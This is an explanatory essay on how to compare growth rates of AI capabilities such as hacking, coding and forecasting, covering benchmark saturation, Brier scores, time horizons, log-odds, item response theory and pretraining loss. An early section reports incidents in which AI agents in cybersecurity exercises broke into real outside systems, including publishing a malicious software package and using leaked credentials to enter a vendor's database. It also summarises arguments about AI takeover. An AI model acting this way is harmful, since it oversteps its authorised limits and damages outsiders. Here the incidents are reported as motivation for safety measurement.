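# Comparing growth rates of different AI capabilities on a common scale

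## The question and the background it needs

The best AI models of 2026 are far better than the best of 2023 at writing software, finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and estimating the chances of future events. The question is whether these skills have grown at the same speed, and in particular whether coding and hacking skills have grown faster than foresight, the ability to predict what will happen, including the effects of one's own actions. This is hard to answer from test results because each kind of test is scored in its own unit, and there is no agreed way to convert a gain in one unit into a gain in another.

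### Why people compare these skills

The question comes from a worry about accidents. An agent that can break into a company's network but has little idea of the consequences could cause a catastrophe unintentionally.

Small versions of this have already happened. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each, the model had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account at PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security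 vendor's database. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the exercise. It attributed the behavior to "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that favored continuing.

That seems to have been only partly a failure of foresight. Anthropic's researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, after editing the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous, so predicting harm better would not have been enough to stop it. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never questioned that assumption. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack,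 it went ahead much less often. Safe behavior therefore depends on other things besides foresight, and how much foresight matters varies between models.

Some researchers see the danger elsewhere. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI that pursues a fixed goal which imperfectly captures human wishes. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently advanced capabilities lead such an AI to catastrophic outcomes, while simple or random behavior stays safe. On their account, the risk comes from extraordinary competence, and better foresight might well make things worse by helping the AI pursue the wrong goal. By contrast, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) argues that stories of AI takeover usually feature a brilliant AI because they assume it must defeat a reasonably competent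 civilization, and that real people are often less competent than that.

These positions can both be right about different periods. If AI can do damage well before it has the foresight to avoid it, accidents will be a large part of the danger for a time. If foresight keeps pace, that period will be short and the AI's goals will matter more. Comparing how fast the two capabilities grow is therefore useful even to someone undecided between the positions.

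There is also reason to suspect that growth is uneven. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check success automatically, such as by testing whether code runs correctly or whether an intruder obtained a secret file. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But designing evaluations depends more on judgment than on prediction, and forecasting questions eventually get clear answers that a computer can score. The argument is a reason to look for a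 gap, but it can't show that one exists.

### From a test to a trend

A model is a trained AI system such as GPT-4 or Claude Opus 4.6. An agent is a model together with software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps, seeing the result of each before choosing the next. Most results on coding and hacking come from agents, so they depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

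A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of right answers. One of the best-known benchmarks is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, on which random guessing scores 25%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces the MMLU scores of successive OpenAI models: 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

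To turn scores like these into a trend, an analyst plots each one against the model's release date, discards every model that was not the best measured at its release, and fits a line or curve through the rest. The result is called a frontier trend. Companies also release small, cheap models that score below older, larger ones, and including them would mix changes in what is possible with changes in what companies choose to sell.

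The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tracks hacking skill in this way. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a curve fitted only to the most capable models at any given time, and it illustrates two weaknesses of the procedure. First, release dates are an imperfect way to date capabilities, since AISI got stronger results from a later version of Claude Mythos Preview than from an earlier one with the same name. Second, the curve rests on few points. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months, though leaving out any single model moved that figure only to somewhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

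A growth rate can be more certain than the individual estimates it is fitted to. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data on software tasks to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizon estimates for individual models were much less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This gives some support for comparing growth rates.

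The MMLU scores show another problem. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the frontier rose 42.5 points in about three years, or roughly 14 points a year. Extended by one more year, that line passes 100%, which no model can score. The actual gains after 2023 were 2.3 points and then 1.5, because the test had saturated, meaning the best models scored so near its maximum that it no longer separated them. Lee notes that the practical maximum is about 93%, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Saturation flattens a trend even if models are still improving, so the plot alone can wrongly suggest that progress has nearly stopped.

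Researchers respond by writing harder tests. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025 with a top score of 13.4%, and by April 2026 the leading model had reached 44.7%. These scores can't simply extend the trend line from MMLU, because there is no obvious way to say how much harder the new test is.

When a test reports a task length instead of a percentage, saturation widens the margin of error. Once a model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the upper limit of its ability precisely. METR estimated a task length of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

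### Three results in three units

Percentages are the most familiar unit. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

The second unit is human working time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. The time horizon measures how hard the task is. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it does not measure how long the AI itself works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. According to Lee, GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed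 tasks of about 12 hours. METR has since added longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models reach about a human working week on the new set.

Forecasting needs a unit of another kind, because a single forecast is rarely just right or wrong. The usual choice is the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that a bill will pass. If it passes, the outcome counts as 1, and the forecast scores the squared difference:

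(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

If the bill fails, the outcome counts as 0, and the same forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times the 0.04 it would score if the bill passed. The Brier score for a set of questions is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1.

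A Brier score of zero is usually impossible to achieve because some events depend partly on chance. Suppose a forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.8, and 80% of them happen. The average score is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and nobody can expect to do better if nothing known beforehand distinguishes the events. Every set of questions has a minimum expected score like this, but nobody knows exactly what it is.

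The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports Brier scores from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters, people selected for an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, and AI scores were improving by about 0.016 a year.

| Skill | Result | Unit | Direction and limit |
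|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers (AISI) | From just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% | Share of apprentice-level tasks solved | Higher is better; stops at 100% |
| Writing software (Lee, from METR's data) | From 4 minutes in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026 | Length of task in human working time | Higher is better; no fixed limit |
| Predicting events (Forecasting Research Institute) | 0.101, improving by about 0.016 a year | Brier score | Lower is better; stops at or above 0 |

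Turning each row into a multiple makes progress in forecasting look smaller than it is. Measured that way, hacking improved about fivefold, software work improved 180-fold in just under three years, and forecasting error shrank by about a sixth in a year. But the superforecasters, who are some of the best human forecasters, were only 0.020 Brier points ahead of GPT-4.5. At 0.016 points a year, AI would close that gap in fifteen months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

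Even within one unit, the size of a gap depends on how it is calculated. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gives spring 2026 Brier scores, on the benchmark's questions taken from prediction markets, of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. (Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasters doing well.) The gap is 0.020, the same as in the earlier comparison with GPT-4.5. But the AI's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' on the market questions, while GPT-4.5's was only about 25% larger in the earlier comparison. ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the index runs from 0% for maximally wrong to 100% for perfect, with 50% for an uninformed guess. On this index, the earlier gap is 3.3 points and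 the gap on market questions is 4.5. The second gap is therefore the same size as the first in Brier scores, about a third larger on the Brier Index, and about twice as large as a percentage of the superforecasters' error.

Measuring tasks in hours of work has the same defect. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the jump from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

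Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that test scores can usually rank models but don't measure how far apart they are. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. Lewis compares two popular charts of AI progress. One plots a combined index of many benchmarks and shows a shallow, nearly straight line, while the other plots time horizons and rises exponentially. Lewis considers them essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, neither of which is the right one, and calls this "a counsel of despair".

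Even with a better unit, most forecasting questions would differ from the predictions an agent needs to make to avoid an accident. They concern elections, prices and other events that the forecaster does not influence, whereas the agent has to predict what its own action would change. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on questions like "if this happens, what follows?" than on ordinary ones, and that researchers are still building a proper measurement.

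Researchers have four main tools for making comparisons of growth rates across AI capabilities less arbitrary. Item response theory, a family of statistical models also used in human intelligence testing, places AI models and test tasks on a single scale. Time horizons measure different skills in a common unit, human working time. Human baselines allow AI scores to be compared with those of people, such as the median expert, and allow researchers to date when AI reached that level. Adjustments for elicitation correct a score for the prompts, tools and computing budget used to obtain it.

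## What "growing faster" can mean

An analyst can subtract one number from another, or divide one gain by another, using the output of any of these tools. Whether the result reflects anything about the skills depends on the kind of scale the tool uses.

### Three kinds of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. On an interval scale, each unit is the same size. Celsius is an interval scale, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is just the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so it supports multiples too. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero.

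The kind of scale a set of numbers is on depends on what the numbers are used for. As Lewis points out, benchmark scores are a ratio scale for performance on the benchmark itself, where 20% is double 10%. But as a measure of the skill being tested, they are only ordinal. A rise from 90% to 97% might take more or less improvement than a rise from 50% to 70%, depending on how hard the last questions are.

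Analysts often convert percentages into log-odds, which spread out the scores near the top. The odds of success are the chance of success, p, divided by the chance of failure, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A success rate of 50% has log-odds of 0. A rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20, and a rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1 and log-odds of 4.60. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a model that goes from 99% to 99.9% gains 2.3 units, although its success rate rises by only 0.9 percentage points.

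The choice between these scales can change which skill appears to grow faster. Suppose that in one year the best AI goes from 50% to 70% at skill A and from 90% to 97% at skill B.

| Way of measuring the gain | Skill A | Skill B | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 20 | 7 | A |
| Log-odds | 0.85 | 1.28 | B |
| New error rate as a fraction of the old | 0.6 | 0.3 | B |
| Chance of ten successes in a row | up 2.7 points | up 39 points | B |

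All four rows are correct, and which one matters depends on what the skill is for. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless unless it is almost perfectly reliable, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. Hacking and foresight may differ in the same way, so equal percentages in the two skills could mean quite different things in practice. An attacker who can easily retry needs only one success, while an agent that foresees the harm in 90% of its dangerous actions still misses it in about one in ten.

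### What survives a change of scale

Suppose an analyst replaces every score x on a test with f(x), where f is any function that always increases, such as the conversion from percentages to log-odds. This changes neither the order of the models nor the crossing date, which is when the best AI first reaches some fixed level. If the score passes 80 in March, f(score) passes f(80) in March too. Crossing dates are therefore useful for comparing skills whose tests have nothing else in common.

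Which of two gains is larger usually depends on the scale. The exception is when both gains are on the same test and one contains the other. If two developers' models both start at 50%, and one reaches 55% while the other reaches 90%, the second developer's gain is larger under every increasing function of the score. The gains in the table, from 50 to 70 and from 90 to 97, don't overlap, so either can be the larger, depending on the function. They also come from different tests, and each test may need its own function.

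A claim that one skill has sped up compares the skill's later rate of growth with its earlier one. If a score goes from 10 to 20 to 40 in successive years, the yearly gain doubles from 10 to 20. Multiplying the scores by 1.8 and adding 32, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, gives 50, 68 and 104. The gains are then 18 and 36, so the later rate is still twice the earlier one. Any linear rescaling preserves that ratio because it multiplies both rates by the same number. But taking logarithms to base 2 gives 3.32, 4.32 and 5.32, so the gains are equal and the acceleration disappears. A claim about acceleration therefore requires an interval scale for that skill, but not a scale shared with other skills.

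The claim that coding grows twice as fast as foresight requires a shared scale. Even with a perfect interval scale for each skill, an analyst could change the unit for coding but not for foresight, which would change the ratio of the two rates. Without a shared scale, comparing the rates is like asking whether a child's height in centimetres is growing faster than the child's vocabulary in words. The analyst needs a reason to count one unit of coding as equal to one unit of foresight.

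Doubling times partly get around this, since they are in months whatever the original unit was. An error that lengthens every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that varies with the length of the task can. ErnestScribbler warns that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong, and the available data can't rule this out.

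The doubling times of two skills are also hard to compare because they depend on how each skill is measured. If the side of a square doubles every year, the area of the same square doubles every six months. Similarly, a skill measured by something like area will seem to grow twice as fast as one measured by something like length.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) needs no shared unit because it compares each measure only with its own past. One of its four measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to the results of many benchmarks. The others are the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which requires models to write working code in a few attempts.

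For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the record since about 2023, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A more flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better, so they judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one data point and repeated the test.

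ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures about as well, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to an exact rate.

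WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The data also included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

Another analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the acceleration at 90% for ECI, starting in April 2024, and at 40% for the time horizon, starting that October. The larger figure for ECI means that general capability sped up more than software skill only if both scales have equal units. Whether growth appears to accelerate also depends on the scale. A time horizon with a constant doubling time accelerates when measured in minutes, because each doubling adds more minutes than the last, but follows a straight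 line on a logarithmic scale.

The frontier can also speed up because the leader changes. A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, broke the ECI trend down by developer. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models dominated the frontier at the time. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, but someone who saw only the combined trend might think the whole industry had sped up in 2024.

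Epoch AI cautions that the measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check automatically. None of the four measures tests forecasting, so the study can't show whether foresight sped up as well.

### Lewis's case against any scale of capability

Claims about acceleration still assume an interval scale, and in August 2026 Lewis argued that AI capability doesn't have one. Lewis starts from the premise that calling a new model "a big leap" or progress "exponential" requires equal units of capability itself, not just equal units of test score.

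The growth of a test score tells us how fast a capability is growing only if the score measures the skill being tested and that skill is what people care about. Sprinting meets both conditions easily. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football is harder. A stopwatch accurately measures a player's running speed, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football. Ball control is harder to measure than speed, because test scores may not be proportional to the skill.

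Loose connections between score and ability are enough to rank models, but equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability only if the connection at both steps is almost as reliable as a law of nature.

No existing measure of AI meets that standard, according to Lewis. Log-odds of winning come closest for games, because being good at chess is nearly the same as beating people at chess. Most work isn't defined by beating an opponent. A model that beats another in 99.9% of programming contests has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

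A different weakness of ECI is that the distances between models depend on the curve Epoch AI assumes between ability and score. An early version of the index put the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at about twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the earlier jump had impressed many people more. Epoch's researchers suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later jump feel smaller, or that their estimates for the oldest models were unreliable. Lewis thinks the distances are essentially artefacts of the statistical model's assumptions, so there was little reason to expect them to match people's impressions.

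People design benchmarks to tell current models apart, so the tests change with the models. If newer tests separate models more sharply than older ones, steady improvement can look like acceleration. Lewis suspects this happened in 2024, when many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared just as reasoning models did. In Epoch AI's data, scores on benchmarks from 2024 onwards rise about 1.5 times as steeply with ability as scores on earlier ones. METR's tasks may have a similar shift between a set of very short tasks and a set of longer ones. If so, ECI and the time horizon would share the same distortion, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks.

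Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and an obvious alternative explanation is that reasoning models really did improve faster. WeirdML fits both explanations. It is a single test, so it has no join between old and new benchmarks, but it also forbids the tools that recent training has concentrated on. The breakdown by developer counts somewhat against Lewis's explanation, because the same index measured both companies' models, but Anthropic's trend bent more than a year after OpenAI's. That isn't decisive either, since the newer tests may favour reasoning models and the two companies may have adopted reasoning training at different times.

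At the end of the essay, Lewis considers the more hopeful reply that AI measurement might develop as temperature measurement did, but isn't optimistic about it. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so early thermometers differed systematically in the size of a degree. Scientists eventually arrived at a real scale by improving the instruments and the theory together. But measures of AI differ far more than thermometers did, with some rising linearly and others exponentially, and AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling to check them against.

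The opening premise seems too strong, however. A claim about size doesn't need a single correct scale if it holds on every scale there is good reason to use. Lewis allows something close to this, noting that people can often rank gaps without a unit for measuring them. The gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Likewise, if coding had improved enormously and foresight hardly at all, every reasonable scale would show it. Lewis's argument is strongest when both skills have improved a lot and the question is which improved more.

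### Time and money as units

One possible solution is to use a unit that has meaning outside the test. The most popular such unit is human working time. It has a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one.

Twice as many minutes may not mean twice as much capability. Lewis gives METR's estimates for two successive models, 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. Hardly anyone believes that this single upgrade was a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI put together, but that would follow if capability were proportional to minutes, because the gain of 426 minutes is larger than the 293 minutes reached before it.

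Lewis suggests that the explanation lies in people rather than in AI, because the time a person needs may rise exponentially as tasks get harder for that person. A times-table question takes a moment, while a doctoral exam question could take an untrained person weeks of study. If this is right, steady gains in ability would look like exponential growth when measured in hours, and the logarithm of time would be the better scale. Lewis concedes that this is partly a matter of taste, because one could equally say that ability itself has grown exponentially.

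How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On some maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired to do them. Comparing two skills in hours therefore assumes that the people timed on each skill were about equally expert in it.

Lewis thinks money is the least bad measure. A dollar is the same in every field, and people care about it for its own sake. But what buyers will pay for an improvement depends on competition and on how quickly they learn to use it, and doesn't always rise with test results. While the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR first found that AI made programmers about 20% slower and later found, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% faster.

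Money is also a poor measure of the kind of foresight that prevents accidents. An agent's mistakes often harm outsiders rather than its customers, as with the security vendor whose database Claude Mythos 5 broke into. A developer might therefore earn very little from an improvement that matters a great deal to outsiders.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the unit that people have argued about most recently. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. To measure the loss, researchers take text the model has never seen, record the probability it gives each actual next token, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of −ln 0.5, or 0.69.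 At 0.6, the loss would be 0.51, so a lower loss means better prediction.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed prediction loss as a common yardstick for developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should track the quality of the predictor. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own losses, which *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He wants developers to agree on limits, and not to go past each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

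Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve and some objections. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but says it doesn't account for the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises two further objections: developers can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test text, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

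The figures that oaoage reproduces make the omission look serious. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, at 0.876, but scored only 137. So loss doesn't reliably rank finished models by capability, which even a poor benchmark can usually do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

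Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress loss fails to capture, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, newer ones gained 6.9 ECI points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. Roughly half of the progress therefore happened without any improvement in loss, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Both rates are in ECI points, so the unit cancels, but the result still assumes that those points are of equal size. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading companies' private models.

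Progress also appears to have sped up recently when measured by loss, but not when measured by ECI. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break at that point. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat.

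The sudden fall may have a more mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied all the accumulated improvements at once. If so, the sevenfold figure mostly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and Techkoll reports that it had been falling more steadily before then. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the levels of their curves aren't comparable.

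Loss has a more basic limitation for comparing coding with foresight, because it gives one number for a whole model. Researchers could calculate it separately, in the same unit, for program code and for news reports written after the model's training. But code is usually easier to predict than news, and a fall of 0.1 in both needn't reflect the same gain in skill.

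## Item response theory: one scale for models and tests

A benchmark score depends on how capable the model is and how hard the test is. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the two separately. Specialists in educational testing developed it to compare students who had taken different exams, and AI researchers use it to compare models that have taken different benchmarks.

### The formula

IRT normally deals with single questions, called items. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) describes the two simplest versions. The one-parameter version gives each test-taker a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. The two-parameter version adds a number for how sharply each question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

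Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the two-parameter version to whole benchmarks, with a model's average score in place of the chance of answering one question correctly:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It reverses the conversion from percentages to log-odds, so the formula can also take this form:

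log-odds of the score = α(C − D)

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above. Epoch AI compares a model's capability to a chess player's Elo rating, and a benchmark's difficulty to the rating of a chess puzzle.

The slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML with ARC-AGI, a test of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch's index, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI. A steep slope usually means that the questions are about equally hard, so a model that can solve one can solve most of the others.

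### How overlapping results link models

Suppose model X has taken only an easy test, model Z has taken only a hard one, and model Y has taken both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – |
| Y | 88% | 12% |
| Z | – | 73% |

Let both slopes be 1, and let the easy test have a difficulty of 0. X scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0. Y's 88% on the same test has log-odds of 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard test, Y's 12% has log-odds of −2, so the test is two units above Y, at 4. Z's 73% on the hard test has log-odds of 1, so Z is one unit above the test, at 5.

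Z is therefore five units more capable than X, although they took no test in common. The formula also predicts that Z would score about 99% on the easy test and X about 2% on the hard one. Neither test alone could have measured the gap well, because one of the two models would have scored close to the maximum or minimum.

The result depends on the slope assumed for the hard test. If that slope were 2, Y's log-odds of −2 would put Y one unit below the hard test, and Z would be half a unit above it. The same scores would then put Y and Z 1.5 units apart, half the original gap.

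To estimate the slope, an analyst needs a second model that has taken both tests. Suppose it scores 95% on the easy test. That score has log-odds of 3, so the model is one unit more capable than Y. If it scores 27% on the hard test, its log-odds there are also one unit higher than Y's, so the slope is 1. If it scores 50%, its log-odds are two units higher, so the slope is 2. With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best reproduce the scores.

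### What one unit means

The scores don't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the choice of zero and unit doesn't affect whether one gap is larger than another.

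The shape of the curve affects how much capability a given gain in score represents. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% takes one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. If the curve is instead a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, equal gains in percentage points take equal gains in capability, so the first step takes about one and a half times as large a gain in capability as the second.

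Ho and colleagues fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line to the same data. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%, and the two were about equally accurate on scores held back from the fit. These results therefore gave little reason to prefer one set of intervals to the other.

Lewis points to a further assumption, that every benchmark's curve has the same shape apart from being shifted or stretched. Without it, an analyst is left with something like Mokken scaling, which can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters mainly for small gaps. ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so the overall picture would look much the same with a different curve.

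Even if the logistic curve is exactly right, equal steps are partly a matter of how one writes the formula. Define a model's strength as S = e^C and a test's resistance as R = e^D. The same formula then becomes:

score = S^α / (S^α + R^α)

The two scales predict exactly the same score for every model on every test. But a model line that gains 0.55 units of C each year grows linearly on the first scale and exponentially on the second, where its strength rises by 73% a year. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, and says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That is a reasonable convention, but no test result could show that the linear scale is the true one.

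### From the Rosetta Stone paper to today's index

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. They left out models with three or fewer scores because those models do little to connect the benchmarks with each other.

A single capability estimate per model predicted benchmark scores quite well. The average R², the share of variation explained, was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The estimates also correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks).

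The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When the researchers repeatedly dropped random sets of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54, so the overall trend doesn't depend on a few particular benchmarks. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers publish their results than on those for which they don't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

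The acceleration in April 2024 is less certain. When the researchers tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average.

The ECI is the continuously updated version of this work. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI first rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest achievable score counts as 1. This can make a large difference when a benchmark contains faulty questions. For example, 43% of the questions in the main part of the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, turned out to contain errors. For each model, Epoch AI takes the best score on each benchmark across different settings.

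Ho and colleagues originally looked for the single set of values that minimized the squared errors. The method is now Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and it allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. For example, Epoch AI gives o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The two models that fix the scale have no interval, so the other models' intervals describe their position relative to those two. A model's score can also change without any new test of that model, because each update re-estimates everything from all the data, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains.

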